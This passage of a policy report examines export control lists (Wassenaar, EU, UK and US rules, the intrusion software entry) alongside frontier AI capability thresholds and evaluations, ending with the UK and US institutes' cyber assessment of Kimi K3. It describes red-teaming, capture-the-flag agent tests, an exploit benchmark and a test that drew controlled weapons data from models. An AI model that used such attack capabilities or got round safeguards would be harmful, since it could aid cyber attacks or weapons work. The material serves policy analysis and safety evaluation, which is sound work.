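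| EU regulation appears in the Official Journal | 19 November 2026 | 350 |
| Planned start of the UK regulations | 1 December 2026 | 362 |

The UK government's notice, which Mr. Sanctions reposted as updated on 11 November, still made the British start date subject to parliamentary procedure.

Most of the delay came before any legislature was involved. The Commission took 284 days to announce its text, and the scrutiny period and publication took another 66. In Britain, the regulations were due to take effect only four weeks after reaching Parliament. Governments could save months by drafting faster, without changing the consensus rule or shortening parliamentary scrutiny. They have some reason to wait, because the annual update combines changes from several regimes, so exporters have to reclassify their products only once.

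AI companies release models much more often than governments update these lists. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. At that pace, a company would release about five versions between an agreement in Vienna and the date it takes effect in Britain, and eight or nine in the 21 months after a government's first proposal.

A more capable AI model does not require a new threshold if the parameter still measures the right thing, because the model crosses the existing limit, as faster computers did. Delays in updating the list do more harm when the parameter stops working. The old computer formula lasted 15 years, but the first AI chip formula lasted only one year because a manufacturer was designing products around it. AI developers change their models so often that an evaluation score would probably stop working quickly,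 as the chip formula did.

The Wassenaar Arrangement scheduled its next Plenary for Vienna in December 2026. If the latest timetable repeats, anything the states agree there will reach exporters in Britain and the EU in late 2027.

### Consensus, Russia and the controls agreed outside it

Changes to the Wassenaar list in the annual cycle require the agreement of all 42 members. According to Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), a law firm's commentary, Russia has "consistently vetoed additions" since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. If so, the members could still tidy up old entries but could not add new technology.

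The published lists show that some controls are still being updated. The EU's 2025 update drew on the Wassenaar list of December 2024. It added ultrasonic atomisation to the processes covered by an entry on metal alloy powders, and two sub-entries on the output power of laser diodes, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*. Both changes fall within the range of entry numbers the EU uses for Wassenaar items. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, its members, including Russia, also agreed in December 2025 to revise the entries on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment.

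The same EU update made larger additions by another route, introducing more than twenty entries and sub-entries numbered in the 500s, outside the Wassenaar range. They cover quantum computers, chip-making equipment, advanced integrated circuits, metal 3D printers and the high-entropy alloy powders in entry 1C513. Akin's description fits these technologies better than the list as a whole. The arrangement does not publish which members object to a proposal, so outsiders cannot check how many of them Russia blocked and how many another member blocked.

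States that want such controls now agree the wording among themselves, and each puts it into its own law. The UK Government (2024) said it had committed to introduce its 2024 controls along with "a number of like-minded countries". *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* went before Parliament on 11 March 2024 and took effect three weeks later, on 1 April. The changes included a new entry, PL9014, for quantum computers. The entry also covers qubit devices and circuits and the components that control and measure them, according to *New export controls*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

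The EU has a harder legal problem, because the Commission can add items only in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of export control regimes. Akin explains how the Commission got around this. In a January 2024 white paper, it asked for a way to list items that most members of a regime supported but a few had blocked. In the 2025 update, it then treated promises that EU states had made to one another and to other Wassenaar members as meeting the legal requirement, even though Wassenaar had not adopted the controls.

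Before that, several governments had acted alone. Akin names the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the UK, and warns of a patchwork of controls inside the EU's single market. For quantum computers, Britain's control began in April 2024 and the American one in September 2024, but the EU-wide one did not begin until November 2025. In the 19 months between the British and EU controls, whether a European company needed a licence to export a quantum computer could depend on which member state it exported from.

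The informal group still depends partly on the slow annual cycle. The EU and UK updates of 2026 both add controls on chip-making equipment and advanced computing from outside the consensus lists. The Brussels Times reported that the EU's additions include chips with one or more digital processing units and equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chip-making. These controls were introduced in the same regulations as those on parachutes and ceramic composites, so they were also delayed until the annual update.

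### Interim rules and the 0Y521 holding classification

The United States has faster tools, such as the interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public comments on it. A recent example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to data centres, wherever they are, that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The bureau set the rule to take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November 2026, and gave the public 60 days after that to comment. Data centres already supplying such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence. On the same day, the EU published an update based on decisions that Wassenaar and other regimes had made in 2025.

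The bureau can act even faster by sending a company a letter saying that a particular product now needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia's H20 and later with Anthropic's models. The letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor may remain free to export a similar product.

The holding classification 0Y521 is the American tool closest to a temporary list entry. The bureau created it in 2012 for items that give a significant military or intelligence advantage but are not yet on any list. The Y stands for any of the five letters that divide each dual-use category by type of item, so 0A521 covers equipment and 0D521 covers software. If the Defense and State Departments agree, the bureau can put an item in this class and require a licence to export it anywhere except Canada.

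The classification lasts a year. The bureau can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the United States has proposed the control to the relevant regime. Extending it beyond three years requires a finding by a senior official that national security or foreign policy makes it necessary. Three years is enough for one full Wassenaar cycle of about 21 months, and for a second attempt if the first fails in its first year. But a state that objects to the control can wait until the classification expires.

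In January 2020 the bureau used the classification for AI software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite images and similar data. A program needed a licence if it let the user mark examples of an object, reduced variation between those examples in scale, colour and rotation, trained a network on them, and used the network to find more. The entry set no accuracy threshold, so a program needed a licence whether it found half the vehicles in an image or nearly all of them. The bureau extended the control in January 2021 and again a year later. Wassenaar could not have agreed a permanent entry in 2020 because it held no Plenary that year, during the pandemic.

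Governments can also soon abandon rules they issue quickly. In January 2025 the United States published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in the same November 2026 document. It never enforced the rule, although companies had spent months preparing for it.

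### Speed against uniformity

The strength of a national control depends on who else can supply the product. The United States could restrict AI chips on its own because its companies designed the best ones and the factories that made them relied on American technology. A country that makes one of several competing quantum computers has much less power, since a buyer who cannot get a licence there can order from another country. Wassenaar agreements take longer, but they bind suppliers in all 42 member states, at least politically. China, a major supplier of advanced technology, is not a member.

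When national rules differ, a company with offices in three countries may also have to classify the same machine three times, and it has a reason to ship from the country with the loosest rule. The United States tried to reduce this problem in its September 2024 quantum rule, which allows exports without an individual licence to many countries that have adopted equivalent controls. That gives other governments a reason to copy the American text, since their companies can then buy American components more easily.

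The quantum controls suggest that governments can get much of the benefit of uniformity without acting at the same time. The UK, the US and the EU started up to 19 months apart, but they used the same table of qubits and error rates, so a manufacturer needs only one set of measurements. If each government had invented its own measure of a powerful quantum computer, later agreement would have been harder, because officials would have had to settle the parameter as well as the threshold. It is probably worth waiting longer for consensus on the parameter than on the threshold, which governments will have to change anyway as the technology improves.

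## How do control lists treat goods and knowledge with both civil and military uses?

A numerical threshold can distinguish a precise lathe from an ordinary one, but two identical lathes may go to a pump factory and a missile factory. Control lists deal with this mostly through their wording. Some phrases limit an entry to items designed for a sensitive purpose, and others exempt knowledge that anyone can obtain. Separate rules cover unlisted items that a buyer intends to use for weapons.

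### "Specially designed"

The phrase "specially designed" appears throughout the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. One entry covers seals and gaskets made mostly from certain fluorinated compounds, but only if they are specially designed for aircraft or aerospace use. The phrase can also exempt items from an entry, so half-finished composite parts specially designed for sports equipment need no licence. The Wassenaar list does not define the phrase, so each government has to decide what it means.

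In 1975 the American delegation told CoCom that members had used the phrase "specially designed" when they found it hard to define exactly what they wanted to embargo. The delegation said the phrase meant equipment used solely for a particular purpose. Under that reading, an exporter could avoid controls on almost any machine by finding a second use for it. A US appeals court rejected the reading in 2004, in a case about the export to India of a control panel for a hot isostatic press.

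The MTCR does define the phrase. Under the *MTCR Handbook*, a specially designed item has "unique properties that distinguish them for certain predetermined purposes". MTCR's *Technical Annex* (2024) keeps this term separate from two looser ones:

| Phrase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Specially designed" | Items with unique properties for one purpose and no other use | A part that works only in a missile |
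| "Designed or modified" | Items made fit for the purpose that may also have other uses | A coated pump built for a missile that can also move other corrosive liquids |
| "Usable in" or "capable of" | Items suitable for the purpose, whatever their maker intended | A military-grade memory chip that would work in a guidance system |

An AI model that can help an engineer design a missile part might be "capable of" that task, but hardly anyone would call a general chatbot "specially designed" for it. Most dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model is "capable of" a task, while many list entries require an item to be "specially designed" for one.

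The United States has had a more detailed definition of "specially designed" since October 2013, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) call "catch and release". An item is caught if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance or function. The State Department's version, in eCFR's *Specially designed*, gives the example of a vehicle that carries divers underwater and docks with a submarine. The catch is wider for parts and software, which need only be for use in or with a listed item.

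A second step then exempts some of those parts and software. Screws and washers are exempt regardless of what they are used in. So is a part that matches one already in production for an uncontrolled product. The bureau gives the example of a fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft. The pump stays exempt if an engineer reshapes it only to fit inside a military aircraft, but it would lose the exemption if the engineer changed its performance, such as its fuel flow.

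Another release covers general-purpose parts and software, developed with no particular product in mind. The developer must be able to show this with documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts. A company that sells a chatbot to the public could probably do so easily, but it would have more trouble with a version it had trained further under contract with a missile manufacturer.

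### "Required" technology and the exemptions

The word "required" is the main limit on controls over knowledge. It confines them to the information that gets a product past the control threshold. That information needs a licence even when the exporter uses it to make something harmless. For example, if a company finds a way of stretching carbon fibre during heating that makes the fibre stiff enough for the list, the method needs a licence even if the company uses it to make fishing rods, which may not need one themselves.

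Technology in this sense includes documents and "technical assistance", such as training, working knowledge and consulting. A chatbot that answers a series of questions from an engineer does much the same job as a consultant, so its answers could count as technical assistance.

Three exemptions then remove a large amount of knowledge from the controls:

- **Public domain.** This covers technology and software that someone has made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction, so a textbook with an alloy recipe qualifies even though its publisher forbids copying. A factory's unpublished improvements to the recipe do not.
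- **Basic scientific research.** The work must aim mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles, and not at a specific practical goal. A physicist who studies why cracks spread through ceramics qualifies. If an engine company hires the same physicist to stop cracks in a turbine blade, the work probably no longer does.
- **Patent applications.** An inventor can send abroad the minimum information that an application needs.

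Control lists exempt software that shops or websites sell without restriction and that customers can install without much help. This general exemption doesn't cover encryption software, which has a separate mass-market rule.

Because of these exemptions, governments don't have to try to control information already in libraries, which would be hopeless. But the research exemption depends on the purpose of the work, and the physicist might test the same ceramic on the same machine in both jobs.

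### Catch-all controls

A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. An industrial pump may need no licence if it is going to a dairy, but need one if it is going to a chemical weapons plant. According to SIPRI, catch-alls can apply to unlisted software and technology meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems. They can also apply when the end use is military and the country is under a United Nations arms embargo.

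National law sets the details. Bulgaria, for example, requires authorisation for unlisted dual-use items that meet the conditions in any of four articles of the EU regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used this kind of power on AI, citing an end-use rule as one of two legal grounds for requiring licences for Anthropic's models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

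Catch-all controls need no technical threshold, which makes them useful for technology that changes quickly. But they depend on someone knowing or suspecting what the buyer will do. A pump manufacturer with forty customers can ask each one how it will use the pumps. An AI company with millions of users cannot learn much about most of them, and the same user may ask about both dairy equipment and nerve agents.

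### Intrusion software: the 2013 entry

Wassenaar's attempt to control hacking tools shows how these methods work together and how they can fail. In the early 2010s, reports that repressive governments were using commercial surveillance technology led human rights groups to press for export controls. In December 2013 the member states added controls on equipment that searches the traffic on a country's main internet links for information about particular people, and on items related to "intrusion software".

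Software meets that definition if someone specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protections such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed area of a computer. It must also do at least one of two things:

- take data from a device, or change data on it;
- alter the normal course of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

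The controls applied to the equipment and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. A company selling a spyware platform to a police force would therefore need a licence, but a traveller with an infected phone would not.

Security researchers objected that the entry on intrusion software also covered defensive work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often proves it by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and explains to the software's maker how it works. If the maker is abroad, that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Companies also hire penetration testers to attack their own networks, using many of the same tools as criminals. The entry had no performance threshold to separate defenders from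 criminals, and one might not have helped, because defenders also need working exploits.

Ruohonen and Kimppa argue in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) that the definition was both too broad and too narrow. They think it could cover vulnerability scanners and other everyday security tools. That reading probably goes too far, since an ordinary scanner does not need to hide from antivirus software or break out of a sandbox. Their argument that the definition was too narrow is stronger. Many attacks exploit simple errors in a program's logic without making it run external instructions, so a dangerous tool could fall outside that part of the definition.

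### The abandoned American rule

The 2013 text drew little attention until the United States tried to put it into law. On 20 May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) published a draft rule whose controls included penetration testing products that used intrusion software to find weaknesses. The controlled technology would include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices", which is the daily work of many security companies. According to the law firm Steptoe, the draft would also have removed most licence exceptions for many of these products, including the encryption exception their makers commonly used.

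Google called the draft rules dangerously broad and vague, and warned of a heavy licensing burden for companies that pay outsiders to find flaws in their products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the rules' effect on research. Security companies including Synack and FireEye formed a coalition against the draft. The government received 264 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The government withdrew the draft in July, about two months after publishing it, according to Ruohonen and Kimppa.

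The United States had agreed to the 2013 Wassenaar text, but it now tried to have the concept of intrusion software removed altogether. It did not get the necessary consensus. The EU had copied the definition word for word into its own law.

### What the 2017 revision fixed

In December 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement's member states agreed to exclude two activities from the technology controls. "Vulnerability disclosure" means finding, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, in order to get it fixed. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the change and cited Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who had worked on improving the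 text, as saying that cross-border sharing for these purposes no longer required an export licence.

The later text also narrowed "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it to "command and control". The United States adopted the controls in October 2021, almost eight years after agreeing to them, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021).

The revision solved the researchers' most urgent problem. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), a researcher does not need a licence to privately send a foreign software maker an exploit and an explanation of how it works. The bureau also added a licence exception for equipment and software because the Wassenaar exclusions covered only technology.

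The exclusions protect a researcher only if the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw or handling the attack. They may not cover two researchers in different countries who, out of general interest, exchange unpublished methods for building exploits. The two could rely on the separate exemption for research they intend to publish, but researchers often keep a method private until someone has fixed the flaw.

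Training is also difficult. In its guidance, the bureau asks who is receiving the training, why, what the trainer will share and what the students will do with it. In one example, a company wants to train the security staff of a business partner in a country subject to tighter US controls. The company can train the partner's staff without a licence, but it may need one if a few government officials from that country also attend.

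The rules can also treat very similar tools differently. A commercial product specially designed to deliver exploits that unlock phones may need a licence, but a publicly available tool with the same function does not. A single program that is intrusion software and also controls other intrusion software falls outside the dual-use entry, although US munitions controls may cover a military version.

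Benincasa (2026), in *Cyber Disarmament*, offers an explanation for some of this trouble. Cyber capabilities are changing combinations of software, expertise and working practices, so governments can't count or restrict them as they do conventional weapons. The same is true of AI capabilities. The intrusion software case suggests that governments that define a controlled ability only in words will spend years deciding which defenders to exempt, and would do better to consult those defenders first.

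### Algorithms, training data and models

In a 2026 analysis, Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explains that existing export control entries can cover parts of an AI system even without a separate entry for AI systems. A part may count as software if it was specially designed or modified to develop, produce or use a listed item, or as technology if it is required for a listed item's controlled performance. Whether and how controls apply depends on which part the exporter is sending.

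Basic machine-learning algorithms, the general methods by which a computer learns from data, will usually fail the "required" test. The same algorithm can sort holiday photographs or recognise tanks, so it is not peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, even if the finished tank-recognition model needs a licence. Most developers also publish these algorithms, so the public-domain exemption would often cover them anyway.

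Training data becomes more likely to meet the test as people process it. Raw images enable very little. Once someone has selected the images, labelled the vehicles and removed everything else, the collection shows what they want the model to do. Many arms manufacturers prepare or commission their own data, which makes the purpose easier to establish.

For trained models, SIPRI suggests looking at how far training choices enable a listed item's controlled characteristics. Suppose a metals company trains a small model on its private furnace records, and the model's only use is to predict the settings that bring a tungsten alloy past the four limits in entry 1.C.4. There is a good case for treating that model as required technology. A general-purpose model might suggest the same settings, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, also support all its other abilities, and nobody can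 easily separate the part responsible for the alloy.

So general-purpose models usually don't meet the "required" test because of their breadth, even when they are more capable than the narrow model. An evaluation could show that a model helps with a controlled task without showing that it is peculiarly responsible for the result. A measure of uplift would be closer to the legal question, because if people without the model reach the four limits just as often, the model has not contributed what the list is meant to control.

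SIPRI doesn't recommend stretching the definitions to cover every widely useful model, because that would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. It suggests governments publish guidance on how they apply the terms "required" and "specially designed", which they now apply differently. They could also add entries for specific sensitive systems, such as facial recognition, with parameters that make the related data and models easier to classify. Enforcement would still be hard, because models cross borders as files and some researchers may not realise they are exporters.

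Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) also argue, in *Mind the Gap*, that AI systems have no distinctive software or hardware that governments could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. They argue that training data is what distinguishes a system, and that the US Munitions List may already cover some of the data used in military AI. They propose explicit limits on data for uses such as surveillance and targeting. This approach suits a model trained for one military task but, as they acknowledge, is much harder to apply to commercial models, because developers train those on huge collections of personal and public material that also has intelligence value.

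### When the answer is the export

A general-purpose model may not need an export licence even if some of its output does. A drawing of a missile guidance system is sensitive whether an engineer or a model produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that the Law Reform Institute, an American policy organisation, tested for such output. The institute worked with an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether items fell under its arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These rules protect "technical data" about items on the US Munitions List.

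The institute asked publicly available models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of the list. Every model produced information that would likely count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers did not try to bypass the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably have obtained more.

The institute describes the test as a proof of concept. The test did not measure how often the models succeeded, and nobody built the items to check the answers. The institute has kept the categories secret to avoid guiding people to the gaps, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. A single category was enough for a model to count, so the result does not show how broad the problem is. Accuracy also matters legally, because a plausible design that doesn't work is hardly "necessary" for making anything. The test is good evidence that the legal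 problem exists, but much weaker evidence that the answers would help a weapons programme.

#### Who exports an answer?

Export law penalises the exporter, so applying it requires identifying who that is. Under US dual-use rules, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of the item. If an engineer emails a drawing abroad, the engineer or the employer is the exporter, whereas a user in China who asks an American model for the same drawing is the recipient.

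Just Security's article argues that the company that built and deployed the model is the most defensible candidate, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, so a company might be liable even if the user tricked the model.

The company never chose to send that drawing and may not know it exists. An email provider also carries controlled drawings, but it can point to the person who attached them, while a chatbot's operator can point only to the user who asked. The responsible agencies have issued no authoritative guidance on chatbot outputs. Models whose weights anyone can download raise further questions, because the developer may not control the computer that produces the answer. There is a separate dispute over whether access through an interface is itself an export.

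#### Is an answer from public sources public?

Developers have an obvious defence, which is that their models learned mostly from public material. The article accepts that many answers simply repeat published information and are therefore free. But it gives three reasons why others may not be:

- A model can combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, to produce information that no source contained.
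- The legal exemptions have conditions. ITAR recognises only certain routes to the public domain, such as bookshops and libraries, while the dual-use rules also accept public websites.
- An answer to one user is a private communication, even if the model is open to everyone.

The first reason matters most for advanced models. A licence requirement would protect little if an answer only puts ten published facts in order, because a competent engineer could do the same in a library. But if the model fills a gap between those facts with a correct calculation of its own, it has done what may be the hardest part for the engineer. The definitions in the Wassenaar list have no rule for distinguishing these cases, and an official applying such a rule would have to search the existing literature for every answer.

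An AI company can't determine the export classification of each answer while the user waits. Classification can take an expert several hours and often depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can hide. Refusing every question about aerospace or advanced manufacturing would avoid the legal risk, but it would make the model useless to students and civilian engineers in those fields, who could turn to Chinese models instead.

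### When a test becomes an export

The same rules can apply to the people who test a model for dangerous capabilities. Under the American "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how this can happen at almost every stage of a biological weapons evaluation. A Canadian researcher in San Francisco may write the test questions, an American contractor may send the model's answers to a British colleague, and a European academic may read the final report. If the material contains controlled information, each exchange may need authorisation, and later work to improve the model's safeguards may need it too.

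A first authorisation can take a month or more, while companies try to finish an evaluation within weeks. Companies can exclude foreign experts, delay the release or risk a penalty. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation covering CBRN tests. OpenAI had a commercial interest in fewer delays, and two of the article's three authors work at the Law Reform Institute, which campaigns for reform. The article cites no case in which a government penalised an evaluator, but a company's lawyers may restrict a test because of the risk alone.

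The dual-use rules already let companies share certain biological technology with nationals of Australia Group countries without a licence, and agencies can issue authorisations that last several years. ITAR is stricter, and its exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a safe harbour for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. They also see a benefit in the present rules, because a company that might be liable for a model's answers has a reason to find out what they contain.

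The problem would probably be worse for evaluations based on control lists. A test of whether a model could help someone exceed a listed alloy's limits, or a listed rocket's range, would produce controlled technology whenever the model succeeded with unpublished methods. Evaluators could usually share the score, since a success rate of 40% does not reveal how to make the alloy, but the transcripts could contain the method. A government that proposed an AI threshold at Wassenaar would need to persuade experts from 41 other states, including Russia, and could hardly show them the transcripts.

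## How do AI evaluations decide that a model is too capable?

AI developers' safety policies usually define capability thresholds in words rather than with the kind of number found in control lists. Test scores inform the decision, but people at the company decide whether a model meets the definition. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts twelve developers with such policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these policies also became a basis for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

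### Thresholds in words

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google define their thresholds by what a model would enable someone to do. The table shortens the wording in three documents: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2; and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, which covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI's document is the oldest, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

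| Developer | CBRN weapons | Cyber attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower threshold: significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Upper threshold: the model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | No threshold |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without a person | High: the model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. Critical: it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
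| Google | Critical level: help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale. A lower "tracked" level covers significant but not severe harm | Critical level: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Only Google's threshold covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a category for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

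The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available to a novice in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For its upper threshold, Anthropic uses a world with only the best models of 2023. A model that helps only slightly more than a 2023 chatbot could still help much more than a 2021 search engine, so two companies could get the same test results for a model and disagree about its uplift.

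Some of the definitions include numbers, but these describe the outcome and the people involved, not a level of model performance that a laboratory could measure. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's upper threshold assumes a team with millions of dollars, and specialists so rare that perhaps hundreds exist worldwide.

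None of the three companies has a threshold for conventional weapons, materials or cryptography. Anthropic comes closest, with a threshold for models that could automate the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and "weapons development". For now it tests only whether models can automate AI research, which it considers easier to assess.

OpenAI's selection criteria help explain the gap. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model that helps a factory make a stronger tungsten alloy would fail at least the last criterion, because turning the alloy into a weapon may take years of engineering. Wassenaar lists such an alloy because it contributes to military capability, which is a much lower threshold than sudden mass harm.

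### Four ways to test a model

Question sets are the cheapest method. Specialists write questions with agreed answers, run each one through the model, often several times, and calculate the percentage of correct replies. Evaluators often compare this score with that of human experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for expert virologists who answered questions in their own specialities. This result is good evidence of knowledge about laboratory problems, but it does not establish that a novice could use the answers in a laboratory.

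An agent task gives the model tools and a goal. In a typical cyber exercise, known as capture the flag, the evaluator prepares a computer with a weakness, hides a piece of text on it, and gives the model a command line and a fixed budget. The model succeeds if it returns the text. The score is the success rate over repeated attempts or, for long tasks, the number of steps completed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AppSec Adventures' summary of the institute's work, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

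Controlled uplift trials test people instead. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with the model or with ordinary tools such as the internet, and graders who don't know who had the model mark the results. The researchers then measure the difference between the groups, often as a ratio of odds. In the virus-protocol study, the odds of success were 4.7 times as high with the model. That ratio would raise a success rate of 20% to 54%, or one of 60% to 88%, so it does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. A trial measures what most thresholds describe, but it can take months, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

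In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful it would have been. They can find abilities that no question writer thought of. They write up their judgement, sometimes with a rating, and another expert might reach a different one.

### From scores to a decision

OpenAI separates automated tests, which it can run on every major model, from slower "deep dives" such as laboratory studies and outside assessments. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, then accepts or rejects the group's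 recommendations.

The indicative threshold is the closest equivalent to a control threshold in the three policies, but it is not binding. The committee also uses "holistic judgment", for instance about how sound the test was. Google has a similar alert threshold, which a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. If Google's experts then decide that the model is still far from that level, the company may move the alert threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

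Anthropic started with firmer rules and later dropped them. Its first policy, from September 2023, told evaluators to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation and to leave a sixfold margin before a threshold. It replaced both with general requirements in October 2024, because specific methods could go out of date and the science could not support a precise margin. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve every change. Staff now have to argue from all the evidence. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

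A company that could change its tests without anyone else's consent kept its numerical rules for about 13 months. An international regime would need 42 governments to agree each time it replaced such rules.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra crossed a capability threshold. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber attack. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September, calling Astra the first model at that level. JOPR's *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that the evidence included public benchmarks, private benchmarks and expert assessments.

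Two days later OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted access to the most powerful cyber functions and acknowledged that this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. Crossing the threshold therefore led to conditions on access, not a ban. Control lists work similarly, since a company can still sell a listed lathe if it gets a licence. But unlike a company seeking a licence, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough.

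Competitors' products can also affect the decision. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google considers similar public models when judging how much risk its own release would add. Both rules resemble Wassenaar's foreign availability criterion, and both allow a company to change how it treats a model even if the model itself stays the same.

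### Kimi K3: one model, two tests

Governments have begun to publish evaluations with enough detail for readers to check the reasoning. One of the clearest is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which the British and American institutes released on 23 July 2026 and updated on 12 August. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week before the assessment came out and planned to make the model's weights available for download by 27 July.

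The institutes first used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks starts from a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn the flaw into a working attack. The model earns credit for progress, from crashing the program, to reading and writing its memory, to "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target. TechInformed reports that the test grades 16 capabilities.

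Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier model with downloadable weights. But Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. The 32% therefore measures partial progress rather than the share of tasks solved. If all 16 capabilities counted equally, a model could score 31% by reaching five of them on every task without completing any task.

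The institutes then used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from a first foothold to full control, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The two best models had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

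UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They listed several reasons for caution:

- The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model lost nothing by setting off alarms.
- The designers had built in a path to the end, which a real network might not have.
- Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so they called the results preliminary.
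- They tested American models with safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability, although customers get those models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

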